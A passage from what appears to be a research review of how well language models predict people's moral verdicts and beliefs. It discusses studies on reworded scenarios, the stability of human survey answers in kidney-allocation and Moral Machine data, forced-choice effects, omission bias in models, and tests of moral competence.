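The models' absolute error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded versions than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63 points, which was still statistically significant. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44 points, which was no longer significant. Dillion and colleagues conclude that much of the failure probably came from unstable human ratings.

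With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap that remains after adjusting for disagreement runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible both with no gap and with one as large as before the adjustment. The adjustment may also remove part of the effect the test was meant to find, because unusual acts are more likely both to divide people and to cause errors in a model that relies on familiar wording. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted result does not rule out models doing worse on harder cases.

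Some scenarios do support the charge that people were confused. One original act was helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection, and the reworded act was helping him *into* it. People gave the reworded act an average rating of 1.76, which is hard to explain unless many of them misread it or assumed that he wanted to get across. Other scenarios are clear, such as trapping rats or running a marathon on the course in order to win, yet GPT-4o-mini rated the honest runner −3.90.

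How much people's confusion matters also depends on the purpose of the prediction. Confusion does little to excuse bad predictions of verdicts, because people's answers to the strange scenarios were scattered around the middle of the scale, and a good prediction would have been near the middle too. But if the aim is to track moral beliefs, a scenario that people cannot make sense of is a poor test of the model, since they may have no belief for it to track.

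Dillion and colleagues have shown that models predict average ratings well for sensible new scenarios, at least in the United States. Their scenarios differed in wording as well as meaning, so the study does not answer Schröder and colleagues' main question, which is whether models respond to meaning or just to wording. A model that relied on wording could still do well, since "hurt" and "helped" are different words as well as different acts. Schröder and colleagues kept the wording nearly constant and found clear, ordinary cases in which older models failed. They chose those cases to be difficult, so their results do not show how often a model would fail on the situations people usually ask about.

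A better test would use pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two and that people find clear but rate very differently. Researchers could then correlate the change in people's ratings with the change in the model's. The test would also need current models, since the newest one in either study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. The error gap in the retest of the reworded scenarios is an average over four models, so it does not show how GPT-5 handled the honest runner.

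### Predicting how people disagree

Researchers have often criticised language models for giving nearly the same answer every time when people's answers vary. The usual method is to ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and treat each answer as if it came from a different person. Dillion and colleagues did this 500 times per scenario and compared the result with two more direct methods. In one, the model estimated the average and standard deviation of people's ratings, and the researchers drew a bell-shaped curve from these figures. In the other, it estimated the proportion of people who would choose each point on the scale. The table gives the earth mover's distance from the real distribution, in scale points:

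| Model | Repeated questions | Average and spread | Proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.43 | 0.72 | 1.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.92 |

Every model predicted people's answers more closely when asked for their average and spread than when asked the same question repeatedly. Asking for proportions worked best for GPT-5 but badly for GPT-3.5 and Qwen, and Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. With its best method, GPT-5 had a total variation distance of 0.27, meaning about a quarter of the predicted answers were at the wrong point on the scale. Some of that distance comes from chance variation in the human sample.

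The comparison is slightly uneven because the repeated question was about how ethical the act was, while the direct methods were about how people would rate it. Some of the improvement may come from asking about people. But Dillion and colleagues also tested models on 36 questions about family and gender roles from an international survey, and this time they told the model to answer the repeated question as a randomly chosen participant. GPT-4.1's total variation distance from the worldwide answers was 0.52 with this method and 0.13 when it estimated proportions. So even when both questions are about people, a model can have much better information about their disagreement than its repeated answers show.

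A model's narrow range of answers does not establish that it lacks information about minority views. On the moral scenarios, GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of people's answers correlated with the real values at .53, so they partly tracked which acts divide people. Its estimates of which scenarios people would find confusing were much better, with a correlation of .81.

GPT-5's stated confidence in a rating had almost no relation to how far the rating was from people's average, and GPT-4o-mini's was higher when its rating was further off. A researcher therefore can't use a model's stated confidence to decide which predictions to check against human answers.

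### Predicting individuals from their demographics

Predicting one person's answer is a different task from estimating how a population divides. Dillion and colleagues tested this on the family survey with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model seven facts about a participant (sex, age, country, education, employment, religion, and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside) and asked it to answer as that person would. Across about 547,000 answers from 16,000 people in 32 countries, the correlation between the predicted and actual answers was .28. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in actual answers that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which is about 8 percent.

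Even this figure probably overstates what the model inferred about individuals. It covers all 36 questions together, and people everywhere agree more with some of the statements than with others. A model that ignored the personal details and gave each question its typical answer would also get a positive correlation. Measuring how much the personal details helped would require comparing different people's answers to the same question.

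The weak result may reflect the limits of the seven facts rather than of the model. Two women can match on all seven, including age, country, education and religion, and still hold opposite views about working mothers. A statistical model fitted to the same facts would show how much anyone could predict from them. The kidney models and Kim and colleagues' Moral Machine model used each person's earlier answers to similar questions, which are more useful than demographics. Demographics can at best identify views common among people like Ruth, and her view about drinkers may not be one of them.

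In the survey, GPT-4.1's predictions of each country's average answers correlated with the real averages at only .60, and Llama's at .50, compared with the earlier .95. Errors were larger in some countries than in others. Statements about family life fall less neatly into two groups than rescuing kittens and shaking babies do, so a model has to get finer differences right to achieve a high correlation.

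### Changes that should make no difference

Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of a scenario while keeping most of the words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* did the opposite, rewording scenarios in ways that should leave a model's verdict the same. It used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged each conflict in its original form and in eleven altered versions. They could find the narrator, the other party, both or neither at fault, or answer that more information was needed.

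Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or adding a remark about the weather, changed 7 to 8 percent of the verdicts. Changes of perspective had a much larger effect. Retelling the story in the first person without the forum's jargon changed 21.3 percent of verdicts, and retelling it in the third person changed 27.3 percent.

Some verdicts would have changed even without the edits, because the models' output is partly random. To measure this randomness, the researchers ran each unaltered story three times. On average, the three verdicts were not all the same for 8.3 percent of the stories, and the study treats the surface edits as changing verdicts no more often than chance does. That comparison is too generous to the models, because three runs have more chances to produce an unusual verdict than one new run does. If each run had a 3 percent chance of departing from the usual verdict,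 the three verdicts would differ almost 9 percent of the time. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect.

The effect of perspective is well above the noise however it is calculated, but it is not clearly a mistake. No humans judged the altered stories, and people might also be harsher or kinder towards someone who tells the story herself. The researchers also adapted their instructions to each version, which may explain part of the effect.

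Verdicts changed most often in contested cases. The altered versions changed 8.9 percent of verdicts when a model had originally blamed only the other party, and 54 percent when it had blamed nobody. This also helps explain why QwQ-32B and the other models that write out their reasoning changed their verdicts more often after surface edits. The researchers tested those models on a smaller sample that contained far more contested stories because it was deliberately balanced across the four kinds of blame.

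Changing how the question was asked, without altering the story, affected verdicts about as much as changing the perspective. When a model had to explain its verdict before giving it instead of afterwards, 22.8 percent of verdicts changed. Moving the instructions to a different part of the input changed 22.5 percent.

When two ways of asking a model produce different verdicts on 22.8 percent of the stories, at most one of them can match the recorded human verdict on each of those stories. Even if both match on all the others, their average accuracy cannot exceed 88.6 percent. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a model asked in a particular way, and researchers who try several ways and report the best result will overstate how well the model does in general. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even renaming the options from "Case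 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about how models' moral judgments compare with people's do not hold.

### A lean towards doing nothing

Random errors partly cancel out over many cases, but errors in the same direction do not. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for such errors by asking models to advise on realistic dilemmas or to answer as people would. Their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that in the first study 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. In some, self-interest conflicted with the greater good, and the models favoured the greater good more than people did. In others, breaking a moral rule would have produced better results overall.

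In dilemmas of the second kind, people often show omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. The models showed this bias more strongly than people and usually endorsed inaction. A second study with 490 participants found the same result, and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" regardless of the question. For example, a model might answer "no" both when someone asks whether to report a colleague's fraud and when she asks whether to keep quiet about it, which would be contradictory advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither.

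A model's ratings could correlate highly with people's and still show a strong omission bias. If the model rated every active option one point too low, the order of those options and the correlation would stay the same, but in close cases the model would recommend doing nothing when most people would act. The tendency to answer "no" is easier to correct, because a researcher can ask each question both ways and average the answers. That does not remove the omission bias, because rephrasing a question doesn't change which option is inaction. To correct for that bias, a researcher would need to collect people's verdicts on similar dilemmas and measure how far the model's answers depart from them.

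## Whether a recorded choice expresses a settled belief

Every score in the previous section compares predictions with recorded verdicts, which leaves open whether the verdicts express what people believe. When a respondent clicks on patient A, researchers usually infer that she believes A should get the kidney. This inference can fail in several ways:

- she was tired or misread the screen, and would normally have picked B;
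- she believed it at the time but has since changed her mind;
- she had no view, and picked A only because she had to pick someone;
- she had a view that the survey did not offer, for example that a lottery should decide;
- she answered a different question, such as what she would do rather than what should happen.

In none of these cases does a correct prediction of her click track a belief she now holds about who should get the kidney.

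### Asking the same question again

The simplest check is to ask the same question again. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people online for their first kidney survey and 82 for their second, and spread the ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons appeared in every session, twice per session in the second study. The researchers swapped the two patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. Many people dropped out, so the results cover only the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

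The table gives response stability, measured as the share of repeats on which a respondent gave her more frequent answer.

| Repeated comparisons | How answers split between the patients | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, three clear cases | About 99 to 1 | 99–99.5% |
| Study 1, two cases meant to be controversial | 92 to 8 | 94% and 95% |
| Study 1, one controversial case | 59 to 41 | 90% |
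| Study 2, three clear cases | Over 99 to 1 | 99–99.6% |
| Study 2, three controversial cases | From 53–47 to 72–28 | 86–88% |

The paper's abstract reports that around 10 to 18 percent of answers changed in controversial cases, but the rate was 10 to 14 percent in the four cases that really divided respondents. Individual stability on these cases ranged from 50 to 100 percent, and only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to any repeated comparison. Surveys on other moral questions have found similar instability. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants switched between "should" and "should not" on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

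Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the changes in people's answers. In the second study, respondents had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 seconds for their usual ones, in the comparison that split 53 to 47. Having many features to compare does not explain the changes either, since the options in one of the clear cases differed on all five features and answers were still 99 percent stable.

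Close calls explain more of the changes in respondents' answers. The researchers fitted a choice model to each respondent and measured the gap between the scores it gave the two patients. In the controversial cases, answers were more stable when the gap was wider, with a rank correlation of .54. Part of this correlation arises because the researchers fitted the models partly to the repeated answers.

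They also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of pairs. Even a simulated respondent who applied one fixed rule without error reached only 88 percent, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule exactly. The remaining gap of about eight points does not necessarily mean that people changed their rule, since random answers to close calls would also make the session models differ.

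Models of different people agreed on about 74 percent of pairs, so respondents seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with other people. This comparison understates the difference because the researchers trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, which makes those models less noisy than models trained on a single session.

### The ceiling on accuracy

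Unstable answers limit how accurate any model can be. Suppose a respondent gives her usual answer to a comparison with probability p, and nothing in the model's input predicts when she will depart from it. The model does best by predicting her usual answer every time, which is correct with probability p. If p is 0.86, no model can be right more than 86 percent of the time.

Two of her own answers match if both are usual or both are unusual. If they are independent, the probability of this is

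p² + (1 − p)² = 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76.

A model can therefore match her answers more often than she does herself, because its predictions don't contain the noise in her answers, not because it is a better guide to her beliefs than she is. The ceiling on its accuracy is also higher than the match between her two sessions. If that match is m, the ceiling is (1 + √(2m − 1))/2, so a match of 76 percent gives a ceiling of about 86 percent.

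Measured stability slightly overstates p because it counts whichever answer came up more often. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would look 62 percent stable, on average, over ten repeats.

The ceiling on accuracy for a whole test is the average of p over all its comparisons. Most comparisons in a kidney survey pair random patients, and many of these are easy, so the ceiling is probably above 86 percent. The kidney models' accuracy of about 90 percent may be close to the ceiling, but six repeated comparisons are too few to calculate it for the other comparisons.

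The ceiling limits how accurately a model can predict verdicts, but not how well it can track beliefs. If all of a respondent's departures are slips, a model could miss every one, score 86 percent, and still track her belief perfectly. A model that scored higher by learning that she clicks carelessly late at night would not track her belief any better.

Sheraz and colleagues gave a pooled model each respondent's stability as an extra input. With their best method, accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points in one survey and 0.04 in the other. The small gain is unsurprising, since knowing that a respondent wavers does not show which answer she will give next time.

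### Change of mind or noise

Response stability does not distinguish between wavering and changing one's mind. Two respondents might see the same comparison ten times, with one answering AAAAABBBBB and the other ABBABAABAB. Both are 50 percent stable, but the first seems to have changed her mind halfway through, and a model that tracks her belief should switch too. The second seems to have no settled view.

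Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for this difference in a larger group. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Each patient had eight features, and the six repeated comparisons ranged from easy, with seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other, to hard, with four favouring each. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when there were more trade-offs. They were again less consistent on close calls, this time measured by scores that the researchers had fitted only to comparisons that were not repeated.

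They then split participants at the median, once by how stable their answers were and once by how well models of their successive sessions agreed.

| Answers to repeats | Models of successive sessions | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Shifting | 49 | Relied on more features at first, then fewer |
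| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many features throughout |
| Unstable | Shifting | 153 | Relied on many features, with changing weights |

People with stable answers came to depend more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been either learning what they thought as they went along or getting tired and taking shortcuts. Their later answers are the better guide to their beliefs in the first case, and their earlier answers in the second. The choices are the same under either explanation, so they cannot show which answers a model trained on them should follow.

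The evidence that weights changed among the 153 people with unstable answers and shifting models is weaker than the reported correlation suggests. Keswani and colleagues report that their measure of change rose over the sessions, with a correlation of .74, but the measure adds up the changes since the first session, so it can only rise. Weights fitted to 60 noisy answers will also vary even if the respondent's priorities stay the same.

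Prediction errors are more informative. Neural networks trained on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these 153 people than for the 147 with stable answers and stable models. Noise alone could explain that difference. However, when the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, the error rate for the unstable group also rose over time in three of four tests. A constant view with a constant amount of noise would produce a constant error rate, so something did change, which could have been these people's beliefs or their attention. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell legitimate change from noise in an individual, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

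### When people would rather not choose

Some respondents waver because they have no preference to express. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Most people flip a coin if they are allowed to, but when they must choose, they overwhelmingly favour the patient who drinks less. Forcing a choice therefore makes it look as if nearly everyone thinks one drink a week should decide who gets the kidney.

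Researchers often assume that an undecided person who has to choose picks at random. To test this, McElfresh and colleagues compared the 62 people who could flip a coin with 60 others who had to choose a patient in the same 15 questions. The table counts answers for the more popular patient in each question:

| | More popular patient | Other patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
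| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | |

In the group that had to choose a patient, the more popular patient got 83 percent of the votes. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, that patient got 89 percent if we ignore the flips and 77 percent if we count each flip as half a vote for each patient. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin must have chosen the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time when forced to choose. Many of them apparently leaned toward one patient but did not think the difference between the patients should decide the matter.

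The researchers turned several explanations of indecision into choice models. As in the models from earlier sections, each response gets a score and a random part, but there are now three responses:

P(coin) = exp(S₀) / (exp(S₀) + exp(S_A) + exp(S_B)).

The explanations differ in how they set the scores. A patient's overall score is u, and λ is a threshold that varies between people.

- **Small difference:** S_A = u(A) − u(B) and S₀ = λ. People flip a coin when the patients seem about equal.
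- **Neither good enough:** S_A = u(A) and S₀ = λ. People flip when both patients score low. A variant has them flip when both score high.
- **Conflict:** S_A is A's smallest advantage on any single feature, counting a disadvantage as negative, and S₀ = λ. People flip unless one patient is better in every respect.

The invented patients from the section on choice models, A and B, scored 1.6 and 1.4. If λ is 0.5, the small-difference model scores choosing A at 0.2 and choosing B at −0.2, and the probability of a coin flip is 45 percent. With the same λ, the probability rises to 67 percent on the conflict model, because A's worst feature is dependents (−1.0) and B's is years of life (−0.8).

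McElfresh and colleagues fitted these and other models to 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once in 40 comparisons. The small-difference model fitted best for 29 of them, and the model in which both patients score high fitted best for 22. A small neural network was best for 30, though it doesn't explain their indecision, and the conflict model was best for nobody. Some of these rankings must be due to luck, because each model learned from only 20 answers per person. Still, they count against the usual assumption that people are undecided only when the options are about equal.

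The conflict model may also have failed because it is crude. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a more flexible model, in which a person has several priorities and adds up the evidence for each option separately. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich has almost no evidence for either option, so she is indifferent. If the choice is between her mother and a thousand strangers, she is in conflict because she has strong evidence for both. An ordinary choice model uses only the difference between the two totals, so it can treat both cases as ties. In their simulations, letting respondents report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

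### An option the survey leaves out

A respondent may also have a firm view that the survey does not let her express. The forced choices in the Moral Machine suggest that people want cars to favour women over men and people of high status over those of low status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the format produces this result. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should treat pairs of groups such as men and women. Half could only choose which group to save, and their answers resembled the Moral Machine's. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7 percent chose to save women, but 97.9 percent of those offered equal treatment chose it.

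These answers are consistent, because someone can believe that sex should not count and still have a preference about which sex to save if she has to choose on that basis. A model trained on forced choices may predict that preference correctly, but it would be wrong about how she wants cars to behave.

The Moral Machine's designers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the options for saving one group mentioned killing the other, while the option of equal treatment did not mention killing. Few people might have chosen it if it had read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues note that support for equality fell by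 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. Still, 92.6 percent wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7 percent wanted them to ignore status.

The reply also reports data from 585,531 players who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most did not choose equality when weighing humans against animals, more lives against fewer, young against old, or legal against illegal crossing. For gender and fitness, the most common position was equality, which fits the weak preferences players showed in the game. Slider and game choices clearly differed only on social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the game but chose equality on the slider.

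The sliders avoid loaded wording, but each one started at an estimate of the player's preference based on her choices in the game, which may have biased her final answer toward those choices. The reply's check, which includes only sliders that players moved, does not remove the influence of the starting point.

Under both methods, most people do not want cars to consider gender or status, but the results differ on age. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider data show a strong preference for the young. Awad and colleagues allow that people's preferences here may be fragmented and "yet to be solidified". If so, many people have no settled belief about age for either method to measure.

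### Beliefs about the whole rule

Bigman and Gray asked people about a general policy, while the Moral Machine presents one crash at a time. Flanigan and Si prove that some beliefs about policy cannot be inferred from answers about single cases, no matter how many cases a survey includes.

Their example has two people, a and b, and two equally useful goods. An egalitarian wants the worse-off person to do as well as possible, so she values the four possible rules as follows:

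| Good 1 goes to | Good 2 goes to | Egalitarian value |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0 |
| a | b | 1 |
| b | a | 1 |
| b | b | 0 |

Suppose an egalitarian answers a survey question about whether a or b should get good 1. She would give it to b if a gets good 2, and to a if b gets good 2. The question doesn't specify who gets good 2, so her egalitarianism supports both answers equally.

Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable if, on every question, half of the ways of settling all the other cases favour one option by some amount δ and the other half favour the other option by δ. To answer, the respondent has to reduce this list of +δ's and −δ's to a single number. Swapping the two options flips every sign, but the list still contains equally many of each, so it yields the same number. The priority therefore adds equal support to both options and cancels out of the difference that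 determines her choice.

Their theorem states that removing all such priorities from a person's outlook does not change her pattern of answers, except perhaps for how noisy it is. An egalitarian and someone who does not care about equality can give the same answers to every comparison. If both think that a would benefit slightly more from each good, a model fitted to either person's answers will give both goods to a, which is the kind of result the egalitarian most wants to avoid.

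The proof assumes that respondents give equal weight to every way of deciding the other cases, but real respondents may not. Someone who remembers giving the last three kidneys to young patients may give the next one to an older patient for balance. Her egalitarianism then does affect her answers, but it looks like inconsistency in a model that treats each case separately. Flanigan and Si suggest that this may explain some of the instability in survey data. Surveys can avoid the problem by describing who has already received an organ, or by asking about the overall results of a policy, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for heart transplants.

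### What should happen and what people would do

A settled and decisive answer is still misleading if it answers the wrong question. Someone may believe that she ought to report her brother for fraud and know that she would not do it. If researchers ask what she would do, her answer reflects her loyalty rather than what she thinks is right, and so will the predictions of a model trained on it. Boerstler and colleagues were careful to ask who should get the kidney, but respondents in their second study then read in a confirmation window that they were "about to give the kidney" to the patient they had picked.

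Language models also give different answers about what is right and what people would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test of six models with 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a family member. Each prompt asked "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?" The models nearly always answered that reporting was right, with median rates above 90 percent. They predicted much less often that people would report the crime, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. For example, when a best friend was burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report him but that people would not. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their answers about what is right.

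A researcher who uses a language model to predict moral beliefs has to ask about beliefs. "Do people report it?" is a question about behaviour, and few people might report it even if everyone thought they ought to.

The study provides little evidence about how accurate the models' predictions of behaviour were. To check them, the researchers had four annotators read 80 of the scenarios, but the annotators judged whether each crime *should* be reported. If people's conduct falls short of their principles as often as the models predicted, those judgments are a poor test of what people would do.

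## Whether models share people's reasons

A model can reliably predict a verdict that expresses a person's settled belief while relying on quite different considerations from those behind the belief. Ruth's forecast model, for example, used the patients' prognosis to predict choices that she based on what the patients deserved. To find out whether a real model shares a person's reasons, researchers need to know what those reasons are, and the obvious way is to ask the person.

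### How people explain their choices

Keswani and colleagues asked their twenty interviewees to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. Each interviewee chose between two patients in three comparisons and explained the choices aloud. Two of the comparisons, taken from Boerstler and colleagues' controversial cases, divided the interviewees 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

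Many of the explanations do not fit a weighted sum of features. Some interviewees cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One reasoned that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. One first compared the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if those were close. Two thought dependents matter only when the children or the patient is young.

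Interviewees also dealt with the same hard comparison in different ways. One was torn and decided based on years of life. Another felt that the advantages cancelled out, and gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longest. Others gave each patient a point for every advantage and compared the totals.

The researchers then described five ways of deciding, including following one's gut, applying if-then rules and adding up weights. Most interviewees rated the rules and the weights as closest to what they did. But those who favoured weights could say which features mattered more but not how much more. Many also confused the way they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Four of the twenty changed their minds during the interview. One had said that working hours should not matter, but later used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life.

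### A weighted sum and a rule

A rule and a weighted sum can lead to different choices between the invented patients from the section on choice models. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 10 years, has two dependents and drinks. A has the higher weighted sum, 1.6 to B's 1.4, but someone whose rule is "dependents first" would choose B. If A stood to gain only 15 years, A's score would drop to 1.2 and both methods would select B. The methods give different results for these patients only when A would gain more than 17.5 years, so a survey with few differences that large in years gained would hardly distinguish them.

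A larger weight on dependents would correct the prediction for this pair. But for the sum to match the rule regardless of how many years were at stake, the weight would have to be so large that a patient with two dependents was always chosen over a patient with one. The model would then mispredict the choices of someone who only cares whether a patient has any dependents.

Cousins and colleagues designed their model with such rules in mind. It first converts each feature of a patient into a contribution and then adds up the contributions:

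score(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each h is a function that the program learns from the person's choices. It may be a step, which adds nothing for no dependents and the same amount for any number above zero, or a curve that flattens out. The only restriction is that it never changes direction, so more years of life cannot first help a patient and then count against her. A weighted sum is the special case in which every h is a straight line. The model also allows one feature to change the function for another, as in P4's rule that years count only when there are no dependents.

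The researchers compared this model with others on the two kidney surveys and on five simulated respondents. Each simulated respondent was a program that applied rules from the interviews to 1,000 comparisons.

| Average accuracy on held-out choices | Rule-based model | Weighted sum | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kidney survey | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| Second kidney survey | 90% | 89% | 79% |
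| Simulated respondents | 89% | 85% | 82% |

The simulated respondents are useful because the researchers knew exactly how each one decided. One gave a patient a point each for gaining more years than the other patient, having dependents and having waited more than six years, then added random noise. The rule-based model recovered the jumps at the first dependent and at six years, while the weighted sum could only represent them as steady slopes.

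With real respondents, the rule-based model's lead shrinks to one percentage point or nothing. People may follow rules less strictly than they say, or the surveys may have contained too few comparisons on which rules and weights give different answers. The accuracy figures are consistent with either explanation.

Some of the rules from the interviews don't fit this model either, because it scores each patient separately, and whether two patients are "close" on years depends on both of them.

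### When people cannot give a reason

Interviews are good evidence of a person's grounds only if the reasons she states produce her verdicts. Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt cast doubt on whether stated reasons do this. He and his colleagues told participants about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most participants condemned it. When they mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many then gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, and some admitted that they could not explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and argued that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards.

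Critics have replied that participants may not have believed the story's assurances, or may have thought it wrong to take such a risk even if nothing bad came of it. People who can't state a reason for their verdict may also still have one. On Mikhail's moral grammar view, people's verdicts follow rules that they can't put into words.

Still, dumbfounding shows that a person's explanation is better treated as a hypothesis about how her verdicts will change than as the final standard for judging a model. If someone says she cares only whether a patient has dependents, her choices should stay the same when the patient has two dependents instead of one. If they change, she was wrong about her own reasons, and a model that ignored the number of dependents would match her stated reason but mispredict her choices. Three comparisons per interview are too few to check this, but researchers could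 interview people who have already answered hundreds of questions.

### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and co-authors, from Google DeepMind and several universities, apply the same concern to language models in a February 2026 *Nature* paper based on the distinction between moral performance and moral competence. They argue that current tests measure performance and cannot establish competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy.

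The researchers think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. If a model's answers depend on the morally relevant considerations, we have reason to expect good answers wherever those considerations occur, but we don't have that reason with new questions if the model answers well because it has seen similar ones before.

Haas and co-authors propose several changes to how researchers test models. Language models have learned from text that includes well-known dilemmas and commentary on them, so tests need unfamiliar questions, including some designed to make a model's usual guesses fail. Tests should also repeat each question in different wordings and formats. In one case the paper describes, models gave different and even opposite answers to the same questions when they had to write a short reply instead of picking from a list.

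The most direct test of competence adds or removes details in a scenario and checks whether the model's verdict changes with the morally relevant ones and not with the others. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. This tests covariation, but with what is morally relevant rather than with what a particular person believes.

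That difference matters when the aim is prediction. Suppose a respondent counts a patient's nationality against him, though most people would call it morally irrelevant. A model that shares her grounds will also rely on nationality. A morally competent model would ignore it and mispredict her verdict, unless it could keep its own verdicts separate from its predictions of hers. Moral competence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a given person's grounds.

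May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

### Finding the facts that matter

A fact can't serve as a ground for a verdict until someone notices it. The review by Snoswell and colleagues found that researchers have hardly tested whether models can notice the relevant facts. All but one of the 69 papers evaluated verdicts, and 33 also asked models to justify them. Twenty-three looked at how models weigh the relevant features of a case, and only three at whether a model recognises that it needs more information. The reviewers counted only one paper that gave models unfiltered information from which they had to pick out what matters. In almost all the others, the scenario writers had already left out most of the irrelevant details.

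In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested how much this editing helps. They first used 12 scenarios from published datasets. For each one, members of the public and six language models from 2024 and early 2025 listed the morally relevant facts, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and stated what other information would be useful. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs.

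Four of the six models scored significantly higher than the human answers on identifying relevant facts, and none scored significantly lower on any of the five tasks. The researchers analysed the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, like the one for the kidney profiles. Its scores translate into a probability of about 58 percent that GPT-4o's list of relevant facts would be preferred to a human one.

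The second experiment used 12 new scenarios based on unpublished stories about everyday life. The researchers removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details. This time three models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers would beat the human answers in about 41 percent of comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Flash's in 45 percent and DeepSeek V3's in 47 percent. The other three models did about as well as people. No model differed significantly from people in explaining why facts mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

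In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each scenario but used the first answer from each model, so the human answers were better than average. The scores are relative to those human answers, which came from different scenarios in the two experiments, so part of the models' apparent decline could be due to stronger human answers in the second. Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment and did no better than the public. Either their training gives no advantage on everyday cases, or the assessors, who were not experts, could not recognise one.

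The models are also too old for the results to show much about how well current ones find relevant facts. For newer models too, a high score on a scenario that someone has already stripped of irrelevant detail is weak evidence of how they would do with a full medical file or a long family quarrel.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Another approach is to look at the reasons a model writes down. MoReBench, a benchmark from 2025, scores these step by step, using criteria that experts wrote for each of 1,000 scenarios. Some criteria describe what good reasoning should do, such as mention a certain consideration or weigh a certain trade-off, and others describe mistakes to avoid. A model can lose points for overlooking a promise even if its recommendation is sensible. Because the criteria reflect what experts think a good answer should contain, a high score does not show that a model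 reasons as ordinary people do.

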